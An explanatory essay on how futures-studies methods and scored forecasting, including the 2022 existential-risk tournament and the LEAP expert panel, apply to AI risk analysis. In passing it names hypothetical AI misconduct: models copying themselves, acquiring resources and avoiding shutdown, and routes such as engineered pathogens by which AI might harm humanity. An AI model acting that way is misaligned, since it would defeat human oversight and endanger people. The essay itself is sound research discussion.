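# What futures studies methods offer and lack for AI risk analysis

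## Two ways of studying the future

Futures studies is an academic field that examines possible, probable and preferred futures. Its methods are mostly qualitative, and often involve workshops where people with a stake in an issue describe the futures they expect or want. When governments, companies and international bodies use these methods in planning, it is called strategic foresight. In quantitative forecasting, by contrast, forecasters assign numerical probabilities to precisely worded events and later score those probabilities by how close they were to what happened.

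Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, have relied mainly on quantitative forecasting. They try to estimate how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and when AI systems will match people across most kinds of work, a threshold commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People in futures studies, who call themselves futurists, have also run exercises on AI, but the two communities have had little contact. Whether AI risk analysts lose anything from this lack of contact depends on what the futurists' methods can do.

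### Futures studies

Futures studies has its roots in sociology and policy science. *The Story of Futures Studies* (Kristóf and Nováky, 2023) begins its history in the 1910s with Gilfillan, an American sociologist who wanted scholars to write alternative scenarios from a broad knowledge of history and distrusted simply extending trends. By the 1950s the centre of activity was the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation then working on Cold War military planning. RAND produced both the Delphi method, which polls experts in several rounds, and Herman Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war.

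Much of the work of those years was ordinary forecasting. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Eric Jantsch, who in 1967 defined forecasting as a probabilistic statement about the future made with relatively high confidence. In France, Gaston Berger had already proposed a different approach, which he called *prospective*. It involved imagining a future as a whole, then choosing the most desirable among the many that could come about. The field moved toward Berger's approach. Futurists came to stress alternatives over prediction and made the plural "futures" their trademark, while "futurology", a European label for a systematic science of prognosis, fell out of favour.

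Sohail Inayatullah's *Futures Studies* (2013) defines the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of the worldviews and myths beneath each. Joseph Voros's *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (2001) explains these terms. Possible futures are all those anyone can imagine, including ones that depend on knowledge nobody yet has. Plausible futures are the possible ones that current knowledge allows. Probable futures are the likely ones, which mostly continue present trends. Preferred futures are the ones people want, so they rest on value judgements and vary from person to person. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing. When President Kennedy wanted it in 1961, it was possible and preferred but not plausible, because the necessary knowledge did not exist. Engineers made it plausible and then probable, and it happened in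 1969. Kennedy's preference made the landing more likely, which is a good reason for futurists to study preferences.

Futures scholars decline to predict the future. Voros adapts three premises from Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future: the future is not predetermined, it is not predictable, and present choices influence it. Inayatullah contrasts futures studies, which he says aims to open up the future, with planning, which aims to control and close it. On this view, an exercise succeeds if participants leave with more options in mind than they brought, and Voros thinks the change in their perceptions may well matter more than any written list of options.

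The premises are a weaker argument against forecasting than they may seem. Voros argues that nobody could ever collect information precise enough to model the future completely. That rules out certainty, but a person could still give each of a hundred events a 70% chance and see about seventy of them happen.

Inayatullah keeps prediction as one of four approaches to studying the future. When the subject is population, predictive researchers forecast the numbers, while interpretive researchers compare how different civilisations approach the subject. Critical researchers ask why anyone chose "population" as the category instead of "people" or "community", and what that choice hides. In participatory work, stakeholders develop their own account of the future in their own categories. Only predictions can straightforwardly turn out false, so most of what futurists produce needs another kind of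 test.

Futures studies has the usual academic institutions on a small scale. Its oldest journals are *Futures* (1968) and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* (1969); the *Journal of Futures Studies*, *Foresight* and the *European Journal of Futures Research* came later. The main scholarly association, the World Futures Studies Federation, dates from 1973 and has members in over 60 countries (WFSF 2021). According to Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, the Association of Professional Futurists, which serves practitioners, has almost 500 members, and there are fewer than a dozen graduate programmes in the world. Catalogues of futures methods list as many as 140, but Hines thinks most of these are variations and that futurists regularly use fewer than a dozen.

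There is little evidence that the methods work. Reviewers for the International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) read 79 publications on foresight and on horizon scanning, the systematic search for emerging threats and opportunities, and found little formal evaluation of either. Hines reports a seven-year study by Rohrbeck and Kum in which the firms whose advanced foresight practices left them best prepared for the future had profitability 33% higher and market value growth 200% higher than the sample average. But well-run firms may be more likely to pay for foresight, so the comparison can't show whether foresight caused the better results.

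### Quantitative forecasting

In 2011, volunteers estimated the chance that Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister, for any reason, before 1 January 2012. Because the question names a person, covers every way of leaving office and sets a deadline, people who disagree about Italian politics can still agree afterwards on the answer. The question was part of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored to find better ways of forecasting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which forecasters gave probabilities for 199 outcomes and tried to minimize their average Brier score.

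The Brier score is a sum of squared errors. For each possible outcome of a question, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, square the result, and add up. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and therefore gives 10% to its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. In this two-outcome form 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.5 every time. (Some writers count only one of the two squared terms, which halves all these numbers.)

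Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A person who believes in a 90% chance and reports it can expect a score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. If the same person rounds up to 100% to look confident, the expected score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, which is worse. Someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is smallest when q equals p. Skill is better judged by the average score over many questions than by a single score, because even sound 90% forecasts fail one time in ten.

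Forecasters often begin an estimate with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and count how often the outcome occurred. For Berlusconi, a forecaster could naturally start with how often Italian prime ministers have lost office within a span of a few months, then adjust for the week's news. Mellers and colleagues taught this method, along with advice such as averaging several estimates, in a training module of about 45 minutes. They randomly assigned forecasters to the training, and those who took it were more accurate than untrained forecasters for the rest of the tournament year.

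They also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, 60 people, into elite teams. These "superforecasters", a term now generally used for people with a proven record of accuracy in tournaments, did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year results had been due to luck. On forecasts from the first week of a question they averaged 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. This is strong evidence, but the questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while those that matter most for AI risk concern events years or decades away.

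AI safety researchers have borrowed forecasting's tournaments, platforms and markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast and argued about long-term dangers, including AI. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' answers into a "community prediction". On prediction markets, people buy and sell shares in future outcomes, and the price of a share serves as a running probability. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), which discusses both superforecasting and prediction markets, raises the concern, familiar to futurists, that forecasts may help to bring about what they predict.

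AI systems now compete in these places. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows that by May 2026 they were close to the Metaculus community prediction but still well behind the site's professional forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected that on the leaderboard's market questions no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question, which leaves it unclear how much skill the scores on those questions measure.

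Forecasts also come from expert panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Even this definition does not provide a neutral way to decide whether AGI has arrived, so panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that it exists.

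LEAP collects forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Some forecasts are conditional. For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the evaluation group METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions.

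Much of this debate takes place in online forums, which move faster than journals. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk, users objected to how the institute had reported a question in which panellists predicted one another's answers. The institute revised both the post and the underlying report.

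### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on the model that would yield them. In roulette, by contrast, no one knows where the ball will land, but everyone agrees on the odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, treats AGI as a case of deep uncertainty. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the researchers' direction.

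They point out that AGI has no precedent, which limits the value of historical analogies and reference classes. Few forecasts in the field have reached their resolution dates, so nobody can check whose numbers to trust. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the survey's median for the tasks question had been 2060.

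People disagree about whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI risk. Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose that governments still use AGI forecasts, but as material for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Defence planners take a similar approach when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its likelihood. Used this way, forecasting again fits with the methods of futures studies. Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers cannot tell from a forecast alone whether a given action would change the odds, and that two people who accept the same forecast may want different things.

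### Four tasks and their evidence

AI risk analysis involves four kinds of work. The first is identifying ways AI could cause serious harm. The second is judging how likely each harm is and how soon it could come, which is what scored forecasts do. The third is choosing actions, including what to fund, what to forbid, and when to act. The fourth is deciding which outcomes to aim for. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still want quite different things from a world with advanced AI.

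A practitioner interviewed for an International Science Council review distinguished foresight from risk analysis, saying that risk analysts assess threats and prepare for their consequences while foresight explores how a system may evolve. That distinction is fair if risk analysis means estimating known dangers. If it also includes looking for unknown dangers and deciding what future to aim for, then it includes open-ended exploration. A method may then be good for one of the four tasks and useless for another, and a vision of a desirable future does not need a date.

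Each task needs different evidence. A method for finding harms should reveal dangers that others missed and that later proved important. The International Science Council's reviewers found one study that tested this, in which 5 of the 15 issues in a horizon scan had grown greatly in importance after ten years. A proper test would also count what the scan missed and what a panel without the method would have found. Estimates of likelihood and timing should be judged as Mellers and colleagues judged forecasts, by their accuracy over many resolved questions against a comparison group. A method for choosing actions should change participants' decisions, and those decisions should turn out better than the decisions of similar people who did not use it. Participants' reports that a workshop was enjoyable or eye-opening are not enough. Goals are the hardest case because no later event can prove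 a goal right, so the evidence has to come from how people chose it: whether those who would live with the outcome took part, whether the exercise exposed conflicts of value they had not noticed, and whether they still endorsed the goal after hearing the case against it.

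## The 2022 existential risk forecasting tournament and its scoring in 2025

The best evidence for forecasting methods comes from questions that close within months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to apply those methods to a much harder question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked whether AI or some other danger will kill a large part of humanity this century. By 2025 the institute could score some of the forecasts.

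### Stages and incentives

Two of the organisers, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, applied for funding in 2021, when people were arguing about who had predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger recalls that they could find no systematic survey of long-term dangers. People mostly quoted the table of personal estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. "Risk from AI" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. The one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to about three pages. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

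The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from several fields. Only about 30 of the experts answered the AI questions as AI specialists, so the "expert" figures on AI below come from a small group.

From June to October 2022, these 169 people worked through four stages on an online platform. They first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could update again. Participants gave reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone forecast the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how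 much the largest AI training run would cost.

The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, giving cash to the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. Accuracy was harder to reward, because nobody in 2022 could know whether a forecast about 2100 was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that debates about the long term tend to stall because people lack a reliable way to weigh conflicting claims.

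For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. If the experts' median for an event was 3%, someone who had predicted a median of 2.5% would score better than someone who had predicted 10%, whatever either of them believed about the event. The hope is that people who cannot coordinate will predict one another best by looking for the answer that careful reasoning supports.

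A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards predicting other people's opinions, even when those opinions are wrong. Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not be evidence for the low estimates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and that alone could explain their scores.

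### What the two groups estimated

These are the median forecasts for AI when the tournament closed.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

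The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters still took AI seriously. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

The two groups gave virtually identical figures, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. Both groups could draw on a record of impacts going back millions of years, but they had no comparable reference class for AI.

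Disagreement about dates explains only a little of the gap. The experts expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The two groups also disagreed about the technology's economic effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

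In their written reasons, sceptical participants wrote that killing everyone would be logistically very difficult. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and the rest of humanity would fight back. They also expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants replied that people would hand over those systems anyway because AI would run them much more efficiently. They listed routes to disaster including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might have to succeed only once. An analyst who wants to identify harms rather than estimate their probability can use this list as it stands.

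The two groups were closer on how to allocate resources. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question about how to allocate $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In the closing survey, the superforecasters answered it by putting nuclear risk first and AI second.

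Both medians depend on who took part. According to figures quoted in reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI. Karger sees possible biases in both directions. The most worried specialists may have had no time for a long forecasting exercise, and three superforecasters declined to join because they considered the risks too small to be worth their time.

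### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that people who shared their evidence would move towards each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. On extinction from AI by 2100, the experts' median fell from 6% in the first, private round to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on this change because AI news in those months could have produced it without the debate.

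Ideal reasoners who pooled their evidence would have converged much more than the participants did. Karger and colleagues suggest a model in which people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is due in their lifetime. Consistent with this model, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

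Some participants had more mundane explanations, which suggest that a better-run debate might have changed more minds. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback often arrived more than a week later, when they had forgotten the details. This person's teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another participant doubted that written comment threads could settle complex disagreements and had wanted calls. A commenter also quoted dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

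The Forecasting Research Institute tested that possibility in a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely came to understand one another's arguments, but they still did not converge.

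Their main job was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One promising candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if that happened, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the average upward movement they expected from the question was about 0.009 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9).

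The two camps agreed more than their headline figures suggested. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The organisers' definition of a very bad outcome included both extinction and a halving of the population combined with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the danger will come, and people who disagree about that can still support the same precautions.

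### Scoring the near-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

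Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. This weakens the case for using forecasters on AI, though a rule of "no change" scores well only until something big happens, and existential risk concerns such events.

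Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

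| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters'. If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts' 8.6% gets 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible. The experts' advantage looks larger when we compare the probabilities as ratios. They gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for all four outcomes multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That figure overstates their advantage because all four surprises probably have the same cause, which is that large language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and four results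 with a common cause provide little more evidence than one.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and experts were further off than superforecasters. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, where superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect more change in their own field than generalists do, which would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate. That would also explain why the two groups did equally well overall.

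### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

The organisers wanted to know whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried than the others. If accuracy over three years had correlated with a particular view of 2100, people would have had a reason to trust that view. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

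Bayes' rule shows why this was likely. Suppose one person thinks AI will probably end in disaster and another thinks it almost certainly will not. When an event happens, our odds that the first is right rather than the second should be multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If both said 30%, the ratio is 1 and the event is no evidence about who is right, however surprising it was. Karger told the interviewer, Rodriguez, in 2024 that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made very similar short-run forecasts. He already thought it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to settle the argument.

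Superforecasters earned their track record on other kinds of question, and their AI forecasts were worse than the experts'. This weakens the argument, often made by people who favour the low risk estimates, that the superforecasters' record makes them more reliable. The experts did foresee AI progress more clearly, but this gives only limited support to the high estimates, because predicting that a model will pass a mathematics test is a different skill from judging whether its successors will kill anyone.

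The surprises have some bearing on risk, judging by the superforecasters' own conditional estimates. They said that AGI by 2070 would raise their probability of extinction by 2100 more than fourfold. Evidence that AI is moving faster than they expected should therefore raise their estimate, though by their own account even certainty of AGI by 2070 would raise it only to about 1%.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for early work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. By the same Bayesian reasoning, a yes would favour the experts nine to one on the speed of AI progress, but it would still be weak evidence about extinction risk.

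### The LEAP panel

The 2022 tournament ran once, in the months before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show how opinion changes as AI does. Murphy and colleagues planned LEAP, the institute's expert panel, as a series of roughly monthly surveys over three years, which can show such changes. At its launch in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Some rounds focus on one subject, such as science in August and September 2025. In that round, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the organisers asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems.

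The panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first round about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. The question is about impact, not danger, and the panellists are not the people who took part in 2022, but it looks as though events may bring the two groups' views closer together, which four months of argument in the 2022 tournament did not.

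In 2022 the superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts on almost every AI question, but by 2026 their timelines were shorter. Their median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

AI is progressing faster than even these forecasts predicted. When the eighth round opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November METR reported that task lengths, which it now measured at 50% success on a newer and harder set of tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the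 80% figure grew at that rate from May, it passed eight hours around October 2026, four years before the experts' median date for that length.

How the institute presents its results also matters. In its fifth round, it asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own leaderboard. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound "bullish" and that the full report was far more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but a median forecast does reach more people than the reasons behind it, and policymakers are likely to see only the median.

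### Whether the probabilities are fit for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy, mainly because AI extinction has no reference class. An insurer can price a car policy using the records of millions of drivers, but no comparable records exist for machines that surpass humans. No accepted theory makes up for the missing data, so the probabilities are personal judgements expressed as numbers. Most of the field would accept that the estimates rest on judgement. Sarma and colleagues at RAND make the same point about AGI in general, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

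The tournament supplied further evidence for the objection, the most damaging of it from a side experiment. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions and got a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters and the experts. They then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, although the respondents had learnt nothing new about AI. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest number that remained, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" and had no particular figure in mind.

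A commenter on the institute's announcement asked whether the experts' 3% might be an artefact of the same kind, since people who answer in percentages tend to think in whole numbers. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker for people who had already thought about AI risk and weaker still for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as of Karger's interview in September 2024 nobody had run the experiment on either group, and an effect one-thousandth as strong would still change the estimates 600-fold.

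Karger replies that a decision still depends on a probability when nobody states one. Legislators deciding whether to hold a hearing on extinction from AI are already judging whether the risk is big enough to deserve one. With a published figure, critics can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and explain why. Karger compares this with the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is generous to extinction forecasts, because anyone can check an inflation forecast within a year or so.

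Karger also thinks researchers can test how well people handle small probabilities by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This example shows that a good comparison can help, but not which comparison is right for AI, and the public survey suggests that the choice of comparison can determine people's answers.

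Karger's most practical advice is to check whether a decision changes depending on which group's estimate is used. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government will spend $10 million to save one life. The measure must then save 10,000 lives on average to be worth its cost. With 8 billion people alive, it does if the risk of extinction is above about 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 300 times that threshold and the experts' 3% is 2,400 times it, so the disagreement between the two groups doesn't affect this decision. The public's second answer, 1 in 30 million, would reverse it.

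This is a better use of the forecasts than choosing a winner between the two groups. It answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a policy that is justified on both groups' estimates, which differ eightfold, does not require a precise probability. The policy would not be justified if the true risk were hundreds of times lower than either group believes, and no result so far rules that out. The case for it also assumes that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth, an effect that no forecaster in the tournament estimated.

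## Causal layered analysis applied to AI

Causal layered analysis (CLA) is a method for arguing about which questions to ask. Participants in the 2022 tournament could argue about the numbers but had little reason to argue about the questions, which the organisers had already fixed. People who use CLA ask why they describe a problem as they do, what beliefs make that description seem natural, and what solutions they would think of if they described it differently. Inayatullah invented CLA in the late 1980s and set out the theory in *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998).

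### The four layers

A later version of the paper, Inayatullah's *Causal Layered Analysis* (2005), describes a 1993 workshop in Thailand about Bangkok's traffic. The participants started from the litany, Inayatullah's name for the headlines, figures and complaints that most people accept without question. At this layer, the problem was traffic jams and pollution, and the obvious response was to hire transport consultants. The second layer, systemic causes, covers the economic, political and technical reasons for the problem. Here the participants blamed a shortage of roads, so their answer was to build more.

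The third layer, worldview, covers the assumptions that make the system seem sensible. Workshop participants questioned Thailand's model of industrial growth and the belief, which they traced to colonialism, that city people are better than rural people. The solution at this layer was to decentralise the economy so that villagers would not need to move to Bangkok. The fourth layer is myth or metaphor, the stories and images that people feel more than argue for. Participants wanted to counter the ideas that "West is best" and "bigger is better", and to find new metaphors for being Thai.

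Who is expected to act also depends on the layer. In the 1998 paper, people working from the litany usually expect the government or a company to solve the problem. At the systemic layer they look to partnerships between groups, at the worldview layer to citizens and voluntary associations, and at the myth layer to leaders or artists.

### The premise about framing

CLA's theory comes from poststructuralism, a philosophical movement whose members treat the categories people think in as products of history and power. Inayatullah, who draws especially on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, wants analysts to ask who gains from a description and whom it leaves out, how a term became dominant, and how another civilisation would classify the same facts. The phrase "rights of robots", for example, makes people notice that human rights also had to be won through political struggle.

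Inayatullah's fullest example is overpopulation. A government that thinks it has too many people will try to lower the birth rate with clinics, advertising or, as in India under Indira Gandhi, forced sterilisation. If its officials think the problem is women's lack of power, they will consider changing the law and providing security in old age. If they think the problem is the use of scarce resources, they will look at the rich countries that use most of them. People also imagine different futures depending on how they see the problem. Those who see too many people imagine migrants overrunning the rich world, or the rich world shutting them out, while those who see women's lack of power imagine women entering public life and birth rates falling.

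This is good support for the modest claim that people consider different options when they describe a problem differently. Inayatullah also makes the stronger claim that language constitutes reality, which is much harder to apply to AI risk. Whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer does not depend on what anyone calls it. Even on population, he uses ordinary evidence to choose between descriptions, pointing out that birth rates fall where people feel secure about their future, as in the Indian state of Kerala.

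### Down the layers and back up

*Causal Layered Analysis* (2009), Inayatullah's Millennium Project manual for facilitators, puts CLA in the middle of a longer workshop. Participants first map the past, current trends and emerging issues. They then use the four layers to sort this material before they write scenarios, choose a preferred future and plan how to reach it.

The manual sorts statements into four layers. A statement that someone could easily check, such as a forecast of local water shortages within three years, belongs to the litany. "If only government would manage water better" is systemic because it includes an actor and a remedy. A call for a "Left-Green" water system instead of a market belongs to the worldview layer, which holds grander statements that are difficult to verify. Proverbs, slogans and old stories, such as the belief that God gave the earth to man to use as he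 wishes, go in the fourth layer. In the 1998 paper, Inayatullah writes that debating which idea fits where defeats the purpose.

After working down through the layers, the analyst chooses a new metaphor and works back up. Inayatullah's *Causal Layered Analysis* (2019) describes a state library whose staff saw themselves as "keepers of the collection". They chose "innovators in the gardens" instead, then worked out what would have to change at each layer above it. The worldview moved from expert control to creating things with the public. The system came to include workshops and 3D printing. The litany changed because the budget would depend on the number of visitors instead of the number of loans.

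Different metaphors produce different scenarios. Participants in a project for a national education ministry used feeding metaphors to describe four futures. In a market-led system, students choose à la carte. In a bureaucratic system, the ministry force-feeds them. If nothing changes, lecturers continue to spoon-feed them. In the fourth future, students are "AI-fed", with software predicting what each student needs. The metaphors make the scenarios easy to remember and compare, but they don't show which is likely.

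Inayatullah also runs CLA as a game, with one group of players for each layer. At a UNESCO meeting in Bellagio, Italy, in 2013, the litany group proposed the headline "Futurist wins Nobel Prize". Other players objected that their work was communal, so the headline was changed to give the prize to a community of futurists. Then someone playing a critical futurist objected that a Nobel Prize belonged to the old order, and the group invented a new award.

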